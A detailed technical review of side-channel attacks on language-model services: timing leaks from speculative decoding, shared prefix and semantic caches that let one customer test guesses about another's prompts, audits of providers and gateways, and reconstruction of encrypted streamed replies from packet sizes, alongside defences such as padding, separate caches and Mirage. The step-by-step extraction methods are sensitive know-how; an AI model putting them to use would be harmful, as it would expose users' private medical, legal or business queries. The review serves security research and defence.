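Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Carlini and Nasr's tests on services from 2025 or 2026. Their figures describe models that companies have since replaced, and even in 2024 some of the patterns changed within a month. The figures are good evidence that speeding up predictable text can reveal a conversation's topic, but they don't show how much today's services leak this way. McDonald and Bar Or's 2025 study, covered in the section on encrypted traffic, tested newer services but studied packet sizes as well as timing.

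The closest recent timing measurement is of the wait before a reply begins, called the time to first token. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, sent either a very long prompt or one of 64 tokens to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They measured an attacker's advantage in telling which was sent from the request's own time to first token, where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. The advantage was 0.997 for Anthropic, 0.992 for Google and 0.793 for OpenAI. This adds little for a network observer, who can usually estimate a prompt's length from the size of the upload.

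Sun and Xiao also sent short requests just before and after each of these prompts to see whether one customer could detect another's work. They found no effect beyond measurement noise. Customers share the computers, but on these services one customer apparently cannot learn the length of another's prompt from delays in their own requests. The test did not cover the speed of later tokens, where any effect of speculative decoding would appear.

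### Releasing tokens on a fixed schedule

A service could turn off speculative decoding, but it would lose a speed-up that Wei and colleagues put at two to five times. Constant-time serving keeps speculative decoding on and hides the timing. The server releases tokens one at a time at fixed intervals, holds back any that are ready early, and sends an empty message if none is ready. It must also pad packets so that empty messages look the same size as real ones after encryption.

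In the example above, predictable text was ready every 15 milliseconds and unpredictable text every 30. If the server releases a token every 30 milliseconds, predictable text reaches the user half as fast as before. If it sends a message every 15 milliseconds, half of the messages for unpredictable text are empty. With either interval, the server still does less computation on predictable text and can use the time saved to serve other customers.

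Carlini and Nasr estimated how much delay and data a fixed sending schedule would add, using the delays they had measured for GPT-4o. Sending a message every 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but increase the amount of data sent by 50% to 300%. Sending one every 80 milliseconds would add less than 10% to the data and between 4 and 13 milliseconds of delay per token. The longer interval seems acceptable for a chatbot, because few people can read 12 tokens a second. It would be more of a problem for a program that needs the whole answer before it can continue, because 1,000 tokens would take 80 seconds to arrive, however quickly the model wrote them.

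Doing the same amount of computation for every input would take far more computing time. Many large models consist of "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. Kalyanapu and colleagues note that if a model normally runs 2 of its 16 experts, running all of them every time could take up to eight times as long.

Sending tokens in larger groups adds less overhead but is a weaker defence. Wei and colleagues combined the tokens from 20 rounds before sending them. This reduced the accuracy of their attack from 65% to 9% for one kind of speculative decoding, but only from 100% to 52% for another. The text also arrived in larger chunks with longer pauses.

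A fixed schedule does not hide the length of a reply and may make it easier to measure. If tokens leave every 80 milliseconds, a 90-token explanation always takes 2.4 seconds longer to send than a 60-token one, whatever the load on the server. A fixed schedule would remove the irregular speed that made GPT-4o's replies hard to measure.

Asking the model for replies of equal length is an unreliable defence. When Zhang and colleagues requested 60-word explanations, the accuracy of their attack fell from 88.2% to 61.9% on GPT-4o but rose slightly on another model, from 79.3% to 80.3%. They also calculated that delaying every translation to match the language that needs the most tokens would increase the average wait by about 13% for two of their models and 93% for the third. General chat replies vary much more in length than translations of the same sentences, so equalizing their response times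 would add much longer delays.

A streaming service could instead keep sending empty messages after the reply ends, until the total reaches the next power of two. With totals from 16 to 2,048 messages, the observer would see only eight possible lengths, which reveal at most three bits per reply. If reply lengths were spread evenly between one power of two and the next, the padding would add about a third to the number of messages. The user would not have to wait for the empty messages, but asking a new question before they stop could reveal when the real reply ended.

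## Shared caches and the prompts of other users

If customers share a prefix cache, how quickly a reply arrives depends partly on what other customers have recently sent, so one customer can measure that delay to test guesses about another's prompts.

### Testing a guess

The results a language model stores for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts start with the same 1,000 tokens, their results for those tokens are the same, and the server can load them for the second prompt instead of computing them again. The prompts must match from the first token, so the server can't reuse results from "Write a letter" for "Please write a letter".

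*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much time a cache match saves for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a common data-centre processor. At full speed, computing one token takes about 0.045 milliseconds, and loading its stored results takes less than a hundredth of that. A match of 1,000 tokens therefore saves about 45 milliseconds.

Suppose several clinics use the same letter-writing app. It sends the model the prompt "Write a referral letter for Maria Keller, who has [condition]. Follow these rules", followed by 1,000 tokens of fixed rules. A co-tenant knows the rules and the patient's name but not her condition. They send the prompt with "asthma" filled in and time how long the first token takes to arrive, then try "diabetes" and "epilepsy". If a clinic has just sent the prompt with "epilepsy", the first two guesses match that prompt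 only as far as "who has", and the server must process all the rules again. The third guess matches to the end, so its reply starts about 45 milliseconds sooner.

This depends on the order of the prompt's parts. If the app put the rules first and the condition last, a correct guess would add only a token or two to the match and save less than 0.1 milliseconds, which is very hard to detect over the internet.

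The attacker also gets only one useful timing measurement per guess, because their own "asthma" prompt is then in the cache too. They can wait for the server to discard the entry, or force it out by sending many unrelated prompts, but either way the clinic's prompt is likely to disappear as well.

When several fields are unknown, the attacker can guess them one at a time, in order. With 500 possible names and 500 possible conditions, guessing both together takes up to 250,000 prompts, while guessing the name first and then the condition takes at most 1,000. The signal is weaker, however, because a correct name alone extends the match by only a few tokens.

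### Reconstructing prompts in the laboratory

Song and colleagues used this kind of search to recover system prompts one token at a time from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which they ran on their own server with the serving program SGLang. A smaller model proposed each next token. It was trained on a collection of more than 350,000 synthetic system prompts, from which the researchers had held back 200 as targets. They timed each guess ten times and compared the results with timings of a prompt known to miss the cache. This detected 99% of matches, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

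The attacker could take ten timings because the target was a chatbot's system prompt. After clearing the cache with unrelated requests, they could send the chatbot any message to make the server store the system prompt again. An attacker can't repeat timings this way for a stranger's private question, because they can't make the stranger resend it.

The attack recovered tokens with 89% success, using an average of 5.6 guesses, or 111 queries, per recovered token. If each token had an independent 89% chance, an attacker would recover only about eight tokens on average before the first failure. In the experiment, the best-recovered half of the 200 prompts yielded 11.6 tokens on average. The longest recovery was 81 tokens and took 10,260 queries. Song and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the model that proposed the guesses, which they had trained for only a few hours.

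Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, used the order in which replies came back instead of measuring small delays. By default, SGLang serves the waiting requests with the longest cached match first. The attacker sends a batch of identical dummy requests, then the guesses, then more dummies. Each dummy is the text recovered so far plus one very unlikely token. The first dummies put that text in the cache, so the later ones match in full. A wrong guess matches one token fewer and is served after the last dummies, while a correct guess is served before them.

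The researchers tested this on their own server with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. They report success rates of 95% when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt, 98% when the attacker knew the user's input and wanted the template around it, and 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted the input. These rates include partial recoveries, while the table gives only complete recoveries.

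| Kind of prompt | Fully recovered, nothing known | Guesses per token | Input fully recovered, template known | Guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in forms | 56 of 180 | 212 | 170 of 180 | 132 |
| Role descriptions | 120 of 153 | 126 | 151 of 153 | 68 |
| Instructions | 899 of 1,000 | 172 | 997 of 1,000 | 50 |

A few difficult tokens account for most of the guesses. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 when the attacker had no background knowledge and 24 when it did. In one form about body mass index, the attacker recovered the user's sex, age, weight and height in 60 guesses.

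The attack has to send more dummy requests before and after each batch of guesses than the server can process at once, which was 16 here. The efficiency tests sent one guess at a time, so 60 guesses would involve about 2,000 dummy requests. The attack also worked less well with more than 200 simulated users, because their prompts filled the memory and pushed out the victim's. On a public service, the attacker's requests might not reach the machine that holds the victim's prompt.

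*InputSnatch* (2024) describes attacks that recover exact inputs. Song and colleagues say its prefix-cache attack works only if the attacker already knows the template. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) list *InputSnatch*'s success rates as 43% to 100% across 13 areas of law.

Yan and Zhang later tested a version of this attack on medical prompts in which the name and condition were unknown, each from a list of 500. The attack recovered both fields 59.4% of the time from a model with 14 billion parameters, 34.2% from one with 8 billion and never from one with 1.8 billion. Larger models take longer to process each token, so a match saves more time. The server handled only one request at a time, which made the timing unusually clear.

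Some applications also use a semantic cache, which stores whole replies and returns one when a new question means nearly the same as an old one. A match takes milliseconds, while a miss can take seconds. Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use this difference to detect a question linking a named person to a particular illness. One probe detected 81.4% of such questions, and five differently worded probes detected 95.4%. With five probes, the false-positive rate averaged 5.6%, but half of the questions used to measure it were on unrelated subjects. The rate was 15.2% for questions about the same person and a different illness.

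### An audit of 17 providers

Gu and colleagues thought token-by-token extraction was unlikely to threaten real services yet. Song and colleagues' attack had run without internet delays and cleared the cache between measurements, and the attacker knew what kind of prompt to expect. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one extra cached token in preliminary experiments, and a single mistake ends the search because every later guess then misses the cache. Their audit instead tested whether commercial providers shared caches between customers.

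The researchers used two accounts, one as the victim and one as the attacker. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. The attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and measured the time to first token. For comparison, the researchers also timed new random prompts. The null hypothesis was that the two sets of times come from the same distribution, as they would if the service did not share a cache between the accounts.

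They tested it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_t \left[F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t)\right]$$

F(t) is the share of replies that started within time t. If 70% of the possible hits but only 30% of the misses started within 400 milliseconds, D is at least 0.4. The researchers required a p-value below 10⁻⁸, meaning that a gap as large as the one measured would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 readings of each kind, D must be at least about 0.27 to meet this threshold. They lowered the p-value threshold further when they ran several versions of a test.

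The audit had four stages, and a provider advanced only if the previous stage detected caching. The first stage repeated an identical prompt from one account. The second changed the prompt's ending, the third used two accounts in the same organization, and the fourth used accounts in different organizations. The researchers skipped the third stage for providers that had no organizations. A test with 25 victim requests per reading cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

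Tests in September and early October 2024 detected caching at eight of the 17 providers, seven of which shared a cache among all users. The table shows the average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) in telling possible cache hits from misses. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Provider and model | Widest sharing found | Precision, customer's timing | Precision, server's reported timing |
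|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | All users | 0.80 | – |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | All users | 0.84 | – |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | All users | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | All users | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | All users | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | All users | 0.90 | – |
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | All users | – | 1.00 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | One organization | 0.84 | – |
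| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | One organization | 0.79 | 0.86 |

On most of these services, one request from the victim was enough for detection. The embedding models at OpenAI and Azure required 25, perhaps because requests went to different servers with separate caches. Detection was much harder with short prompts. On three of the services, precision was fairly stable for prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens and fell towards the level of random guessing for shorter ones.

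The audit could miss a cache. DeepSeek's replies included a count of cached tokens, which confirmed that the researchers' prompts were hitting its cache, but the audit found no significant difference in response times. Song and colleagues did measure a difference at DeepSeek using documents of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, so prompt length may explain why the results differ.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or documenting their policies. OpenAI fixed the sharing on its embedding model before the paper came out. Anthropic and OpenAI had already documented sharing within an organization for their chat models, so the researchers did not count that as a vulnerability.

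The audit also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model is a decoder, assuming that it is a Transformer like nearly all current language models. The model answered faster when only the beginning of a prompt matched an earlier one. Changing the last 5% of a prompt would make all the stored results useless in an encoder, because each token's results depend on the whole text. In a decoder, they depend only on earlier tokens, so the results for a matching beginning can be reused. The researchers also checked that the new ending changed the output, which showed that the service wasn't just returning an old answer.

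Cached and uncached requests for the same text also gave outputs that differed by about 0.0001 or less in each number. The researchers suggest that the server stored the cached results at lower precision. If so, a customer could sometimes recognize a cache hit from the output, without timing the response.

### Gateways that pool their customers

A provider can separate its customers' caches only if it can tell the customers apart. Song and colleagues found this problem in a document-summarizing app they built on DeepSeek. The app sent every user's documents through one DeepSeek account, as such apps typically do, so DeepSeek could not tell the app's users apart. An attacker with copies of 200 documents could detect 89% of those that another user had uploaded, with a false-positive rate of 5%. Even if the documents are public, a rival law firm or investor would like to know who is reading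 them.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) looked for the same problem at OpenRouter, a gateway that gives customers access to many providers through one account. By default, OpenRouter uses its own credentials with the providers, so all its customers can look like one organization. Between November 12 and December 8, 2025, Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, using random prompts of 4,096 tokens and 250 pairs of readings for each set-up.

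Fahey used two signals. One was the time to first token, with the same test and threshold as the 2024 audit. The other was the cached-token count that some services include in their replies. Providers charge less for cached tokens, and OpenAI's discount on its GPT-5 models was 90%. The cached-token count is much more useful to an attacker than timing because network delays do not affect it.

When Fahey queried the three providers directly from separate accounts, neither signal showed cache sharing. The lowest p-value was 0.008, at Groq, far above the threshold of 10⁻⁸. A threshold that strict could miss occasional sharing, but the providers also reported no cached tokens across accounts.

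Through OpenRouter, two different customers shared a cache at all three providers:

- **Groq** had a cache hit rate of 100%. Every reply that gave a cached-token count showed that the server had reused at least 90% of the matching text.
- **Fireworks** answered faster, with an average of 386 milliseconds for possible hits and 428 for misses. The p-value was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.
- **OpenAI** had a hit rate of 4.8%, or about 12 requests in 250.

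Timing alone would not have revealed the cache sharing at Groq, because the p-value of 0.002 was not low enough to count as a detection. In a direct test from a single account, Groq's cache hits were slower on average than its misses.

Fahey's rule for the cached-token count required hits in more than half the requests, and OpenAI had hits in only 4.8%. Those hits are still good evidence of some sharing, because two random prompts would never match for thousands of tokens by chance. At that rate, an attacker who sent a single request to OpenAI would miss most matches.

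The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider credentials through OpenRouter, which suggests that the pooled credentials caused it. Fahey proposes that gateways send providers an identifier for each customer and that providers keep a separate cache for each one. OpenAI already accepts a cache key, but the key only influences which server handles a request, so two customers can still share a cache.

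Fahey wrote to OpenRouter on November 14 and again on December 12, 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey gave it access.

The study tested only three models and one gateway, and it detected long random prompts without reconstructing any. *KeyPooling*, another study, observed cache reuse across customers in five gateway configurations, according to a summary by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems. The researchers had deliberately pooled the customers, so the result confirms how the leak works but not how common it is.

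### Separate caches and selective sharing

The simplest defence is to give each user a separate cache, so that an attacker can hit only their own entries. A cache shared within an organization is nearly as safe if the members trust one another, and a company can set up separate organizations for staff who handle confidential material.

Gu and colleagues expected separate caches for each user to preserve most of the speed gained from caching, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. Chu and colleagues found that this depends on the service. In one collection of chats, users could reuse 31.5% of the cache from their own earlier prompts and 9.5% from other people's. In another, the figures were 7.1% and 25.5%, and in a set of prompts for various tasks they were zero and 63.1%. Separate caches lengthened the time to first token by 2% to 9% for a model with 13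 billion parameters, and by 8% to 39% for one with 70 billion.

A service could instead share a cached match only if it covers several tokens, so that the attacker has to guess them all together. Song and colleagues found this defence weak. Requiring four tokens reduced the share they recovered from 91.5% to 49% and roughly doubled the number of queries.

SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, shares cached text between users only if it classifies the text as harmless. Every new cache entry stays private until SafeKV has checked it in the background. SafeKV first searches the text for patterns such as email addresses, then checks it with a small language model, and sends doubtful cases to the main model. It makes a shared entry private again if the pattern of reuse looks suspicious.

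In a test with long conversations, the first token took 50% longer to arrive with separate caches than with full sharing on one large model, and 118% longer on another. SafeKV reduced these increases to 12% and 34%. It also processed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many tokens per second as separate caches.

SafeKV's protection is incomplete. In more than 94% of the periods tested, attackers could not reliably tell cache hits from misses, but in the rest they could. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary personal data but only about 50% accurate when the sensitivity depended on a longer context. The paper also gives two inconsistent descriptions of the final safeguard. In one, SafeKV withdraws an entry when unusually many different users reuse it, and in the other, when a few users reuse it too often.

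A deeper problem with judging text by its content is that uploading a document can be private even when the document is public. SafeKV would probably share a company's published accounts, since they contain nothing private. An attacker could then find out that someone had just uploaded them, as in the document-summarizing app.

### Delaying replies to suspicious requests

A service can also keep the shared cache and delay hits so that they take as long as misses. This still saves computing time, but if the service delays every hit, customers no longer get faster replies. Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, delays replies only when a user seems to be guessing other users' prompts.

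An attacker has to try many different endings after the same beginning, and Mirage counts them. The provider marks certain beginnings as sensitive, such as the clinic's prompt up to "who has". Mirage keeps a score for each user and each sensitive beginning, and adds one whenever the user sends an ending it has not seen before. If t seconds have passed since the last request, the new score is

$$S_{\text{new}} = 0.995^{t}\, S_{\text{old}} + 1$$

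Repeating an earlier prompt adds nothing. When the score goes above 1, Mirage holds back replies to that user's prompts with this beginning.

In the example, "asthma" brings the co-tenant's score to 1, and the reply comes at normal speed. If they try "diabetes" two seconds later, the score rises to 1.99 and Mirage delays the reply. It holds the first token for at least as long as a slow cache miss would take, defined as the 97th percentile of recent misses plus a margin. It delays every later token by the same amount, because delaying only the first would release a telltale burst of tokens. Mirage also shuffles the order of simultaneous replies, which blocks attacks like Wu and colleagues'. It doesn't need the fixed schedule of constant-time serving, because it hides only whether the server used the cache.

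In Yan and Zhang's tests, Mirage reduced the success rate of the name-and-condition attack from 59.4% to 0.4% on the largest model. The success rate of an attack that guessed one token fell from 92.4% to 0.2%. Separate caches did about as well, and no attack on them succeeded more than 1% of the time.

Mirage's main advantage is on a busy server. Separate caches force the server to process the same text again for every user, while Mirage only makes some users wait. The table shows the time to first token on an 8-billion-parameter model when 64 users' prompts began with the same sensitive text.

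| Defence | 8 requests per second | 16 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 ms | 542 ms |
| Mirage | 91 ms | 611 ms |
| Separate caches | 88 ms | 1,858 ms |
| SafeKV | 88 ms | 1,777 ms |

At the lower rate, Mirage gave no advantage. It kept one score for all 64 users in this test, so it misclassified their different questions as guesses and delayed them. In a related test, it delayed 93% of legitimate requests in this way, and they took 87 milliseconds instead of 25. In a simulation, keeping a separate score for each user eliminated these delays.

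Separate scores may work less well in practice. Under the published formula, a doctor who asks a second question about the same patient ten minutes after the first gets a score of 1.05, which is enough to trigger the delay.

Mirage does not protect against a user's first guess, and Yan and Zhang do not claim that it does. One guess rarely reveals an unknown condition, but it can confirm a suspicion. Someone who suspects that Maria Keller has epilepsy needs to try only "epilepsy". Mirage assigns one shared score to all users who have not signed in, but a person with 20 registered accounts would seem to get 20 unprotected guesses. A provider can protect against the first guess by delaying every reply to a sensitive prompt. In one test, this raised the wait for an honest user's first request from 150 to 417 milliseconds.

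An attacker might get more free guesses from the same account by waiting for the score to fade. Yan and Zhang calculate that a score of 2 takes about 138 seconds to fall to 1, but another new ending would raise it back to 2. A guess is free only if the old score is practically zero. If the system rounded scores below 0.01 down to zero, the score would take about 15 minutes to reach zero after a single guess.

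Yan and Zhang argue that the victim's prompt would probably have left the cache by then. When they assumed that it stayed, that the score reset before each guess and that the attacker's own prompts left no trace, the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time. How long a prompt stays in the cache depends on the provider. Chu and colleagues list cache lifetimes of five minutes for Anthropic and five to ten minutes for OpenAI, but an hour by default for Google's Gemini and hours to days for DeepSeek.

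Even a perfect delay would not hide cache hits if the service reported how many tokens came from the cache. A provider that uses Mirage would have to leave out that count, or count only tokens from text that the same customer had sent before.

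## Reading encrypted conversations from packet sizes and timing

A network observer works from the size and timing of the encrypted packets in a streamed reply, and does not need to share a server with the victim or send any guesses.

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, usually turns a secret key into random-looking bytes and combines each with one byte of the message. The result is unreadable but exactly as long as the message plus a fixed overhead. If a service sends each token in its own packet, the packet's size reveals the number of characters in the token.

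Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from the company's own model-hosting service. A packet of 95 bytes carried "Port" and the next, of 93 bytes, carried "ug", two tokens from the word "Portugal". Each packet is 91 bytes longer than its token, so an observer who knows this overhead can subtract it to find the length of every token.

The table applies the same overhead to a sentence from *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024). Most tokens include the space before the word, so "need" has a length of five.

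| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Packet size in bytes | 92 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 92 |

Some services, including ChatGPT at the time, sent the whole reply so far with every new token. In that case the observer subtracts the size of each message from the size of the next.

### Turning lengths back into sentences

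Many sentences have the same sequence of lengths. Weiss and colleagues counted at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so "She has a … and a …" has almost 800,000 possible completions with one of each. Their attack narrows the choice by relying on how predictably chatbots write:

1. Split the sequence into rough sentences. A token of length one is almost always a punctuation mark, because even the word "a" normally comes with a space. Pieces shorter than ten tokens join the piece that follows.
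2. Translate the first sentence's lengths into words, using a language model trained on the openings of chatbot replies.
3. Translate each later sentence with another model, which also receives the guess for the sentence before it.
4. Run each model several times and keep the guess in which it has the most confidence.

The researchers took about 12 days in total to train the two models on more than half a million GPT-4 replies. In their example, the attack reconstructs the sentence in the table as "I need some details about your rash", with "some" in place of "more" because the two words are the same length.

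The researchers tested the attack on 10,000 other GPT-4 replies and scored each guess by its similarity in meaning to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. They counted scores above 0.5 as successes. To justify this threshold, they showed 50 pairs of sentences to 100 people, most of whom thought that guesses scoring above about 0.5 captured the content or topic of the original.

| Text | Similarity above 0.5 | Similarity above 0.9 | Exact copy |
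|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 52.8% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Whole reply | 38.0% | 8.8% | 1.1% |

The paper's abstract reports reconstructing 27% of responses and inferring the topic of 53%, but those figures are for first sentences only.

A guess can pass the 0.5 threshold and still get the private detail wrong. One guess counted as a success, with a similarity of 0.66, replaced alcohol's effect on "liver function" with its effect on "sleep patterns". Another replaced foods that help with "mental focus and productivity" with foods that help with "weight loss and inflammation". An observer would learn that the user had asked about food and health, but would be wrong about the user's concern.

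The attack depends heavily on training with text that resembles the chatbot's replies. When Weiss and colleagues trained the first model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4 replies, its success rate fell from 53% to 5%. The rate was 28% on subjects missing from the training data. But chatbots write similarly, so models trained on GPT-4 replies also worked on Microsoft's Copilot, where they succeeded on 30% to 41% of first sentences. On OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, the rate was 17.7%.

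The observer also cannot check whether a guess is right. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples, but found that accuracy varied immensely across other replies and models.

Of the 16 services that Weiss and colleagues listed in March 2024, 11 were vulnerable, three might have been, and two, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, were not. The researchers told the companies and recommended adding random padding, sending tokens in groups, or sending the whole reply at once.

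Cloudflare chose padding, so each message now has an extra field containing a random number of meaningless characters. In the company's example, "portugal" comes with 37 extra characters and " southern" with two, so the shorter token makes the much larger packet. OpenAI added a similar field, called "obfuscation", in August 2025, after a different attack.

### Recognizing one topic among many

A police force or a censor may not need the text of a conversation if it can learn the subject. McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, showed in November 2025 that traffic could reveal the subject even on services that sent several tokens at a time. They chose one question, whether money laundering is legal, and had a language model write 100 versions of it. For comparison, they took 11,716 questions on other subjects from Quora. They sent all the questions to 28 models, recorded the size and timing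 of the packets, and trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They tested each classifier on 20 versions of the question that were not in its training data.

The paper reports that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98% for the area under the precision-recall curve, but its table shows 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. Guessing would score roughly 46% if the test used a fifth of the conversations of each kind. This section's table lists some of the models, with the precision the researchers projected for one target among 10,000 background conversations.

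| Model and provider | Tokens per message | Best score | Precision when catching 20% of targets | Precision when catching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus, Alibaba | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 1.0 | 93.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6.0 | 91.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
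| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 17.7 | 84.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The attack had a projected precision of 100% against 17 models when it caught a fifth of the targets, and against eight of them when it caught half. The two rows for GPT-4o mini suggest that leakage depends on both the model and how a company serves it.

Packet sizes were usually more informative than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100% and timing alone no more than 64%. For Claude 3 Haiku, each alone gave about 80%, and together they gave 91%.

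The 100% figures rest on too few background conversations to be reliable. Even with no false alarms in the test, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.13% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attack that caught 20% of targets would have a precision of about 1.5% with 10,000 background conversations for every target. In its announcement, Microsoft acknowledges that the data limit these projections but says they strongly suggest a practical threat.

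The choice of target is a bigger limitation. All 100 phrasings ask nearly the same thing, so the replies probably have much in common, while the background questions cover subjects as different as rainbows, infatuation and coding courses. A classifier could do well by recognizing a typical answer about whether something is a crime, and then raise false alarms on questions about tax evasion or drug laws. The experiment didn't include a set of such questions.

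Real users' conversations also vary more than 100 rewordings of a question do. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that asking the same questions in different conversational styles changed the volume of traffic by more than a factor of ten. A classifier trained on a few styles may miss questions asked in other styles.

McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's service and found that the attack kept improving as they added training data. They tested only single questions, but someone who watched the same person for weeks could improve the attack by combining evidence from many conversations. Raising the temperature had no statistically significant effect on the attack.

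### Recovering whole conversations

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, tried to recover both the user's prompt and the reply. Their attacker can use the same application as the victim and does the following:

1. Send the application thousands of prompts of the kind the victim might send, and record the text and traffic of each conversation.
2. Find the recorded conversations whose traffic looks most like the victim's.
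3. Have a language model write a reply in the style of those conversations, allowing only tokens that fit the lengths in the victim's traffic.
4. Have a reasoning model guess the prompt from the recovered reply and the similar prompts.
5. Send the guessed prompts to the application, keep those whose traffic matches best, and repeat from step 2, up to three times.

The researchers tested six set-ups on medical questionnaires and contract clauses, with 100 victim conversations in each test. They report that they recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation and had a success rate of 95%, on a budget of $55 plus the use of their own graphics processors.

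The 70% is an average similarity score, not a share of the facts. It combines similarity in characters, words and meaning, and texts on the same subject can score well on all three. The table gives the average of the three measures for selected set-ups. The top row compares the victim's conversation with the similar ones the attacker had after the first search, before reconstructing anything.

| | Medical replies | Medical prompts | Legal replies | Legal prompts |
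|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar conversations, before reconstruction | 57% | 80% | 63% | 42% |
| DeepSeek's chat website | 65% | 84% | 91% | 52% |
| GPT-4o through OpenAI's API | 65% | 82% | 64% | 53% |
| A chatbot built on GPT-4o | 87% | 85% | 87% | 54% |

Scores on the medical prompts barely improved because they started at 80%. These prompts all follow one format, in which the user lists symptoms and the model picks a disease from a list, so two patients' prompts share most of their words. We therefore can't tell from a score of 84% whether the attack got the symptoms right.

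Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the combined score for the prompt and the reply was at least 50%. The similar conversations already averaged 69% on the medical data and 52% on the legal data, so somebody else's conversation would often have met that threshold. They took the threshold from Weiss and colleagues, whose survey had tested it only for similarity in meaning and only on single sentences.

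The improvements in the replies are much better evidence of a leak. On DeepSeek's website, the score for legal replies rose from 63% to 91% and character similarity rose from 0.42 to 0.90, which shows that the traffic had revealed much of the actual wording. Through OpenAI's API, where the attacker could see only the combined length of about two tokens at a time, the score for legal replies rose by one point.

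The attack defeated some deployed defences, but not the strongest. Zhang and colleagues found that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites all grouped and padded their messages, and they did not attack those sites. They attacked services that only grouped tokens, and applications that undid the protection of the service behind them. For example, a company may receive padded or grouped text from a model provider and then stream it to its own users one unpadded token at a time. The provider's defences then protect only its connection to the company.

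### Identifying the model and the kind of request

NetEcho's attacker has to know which model the victim is using. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether traffic reveals the model. The team sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten open models, for a total of 60,000 conversations. The prompts fell into six categories, including summaries, code and logic puzzles.

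According to the abstract, the attack identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the category with 76.7%. The detailed results give 95.7% for the model and 67.4% for the category, compared with 10% and 16.7% for guessing. The classifier had not seen the test prompts in training, and it used only the replies' traffic to identify the category. The sizes of the prompts would have made the category easier to identify, because requests for summaries were typically about ten times as long as most other prompts.

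Pouryousef and colleagues ran all the models on their own server and captured the traffic there, so it had none of the delays of a long internet route. The models had about 3 to 15 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. The classifier chose among ten models or six categories, one of which was always correct. A real observer would also encounter models and requests outside those options, and the classifier would still assign each one to a listed option. Accuracy was still 92.2% when the number of candidate models doubled from 10 to 20, so a longer list alone would not defeat the attack. Rewording the prompts had a larger effect, reducing accuracy on the ten models from 93.2% to 69.5%.

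The researchers also recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs and analysing contracts. All the agents used the same small model. A classifier identified the kind of task from the traffic between the agents and the model about 85% of the time. With only one agent's traffic, it was right 67% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organized.

### Padding, batching and dummy packets

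McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. The scores are again areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Defence | Provider | Without defence | With defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in chunks |
| Injected dummy packets | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

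Random padding hides the length of single tokens much better than that of whole replies. If a service adds between 0 and 36 characters to each token, with every number equally likely, the padding has a standard deviation of about 11 characters, much more than the three-character difference between "rash" and "details". Over a reply of 200 tokens, however, much of the randomness averages out. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2025), McDonald put the average English token at about four and a half characters, which makes such a reply about 900 characters long. An observer who knows the average amount of padding can estimate that length with a standard error of about 150 characters. They can also count and time the messages.

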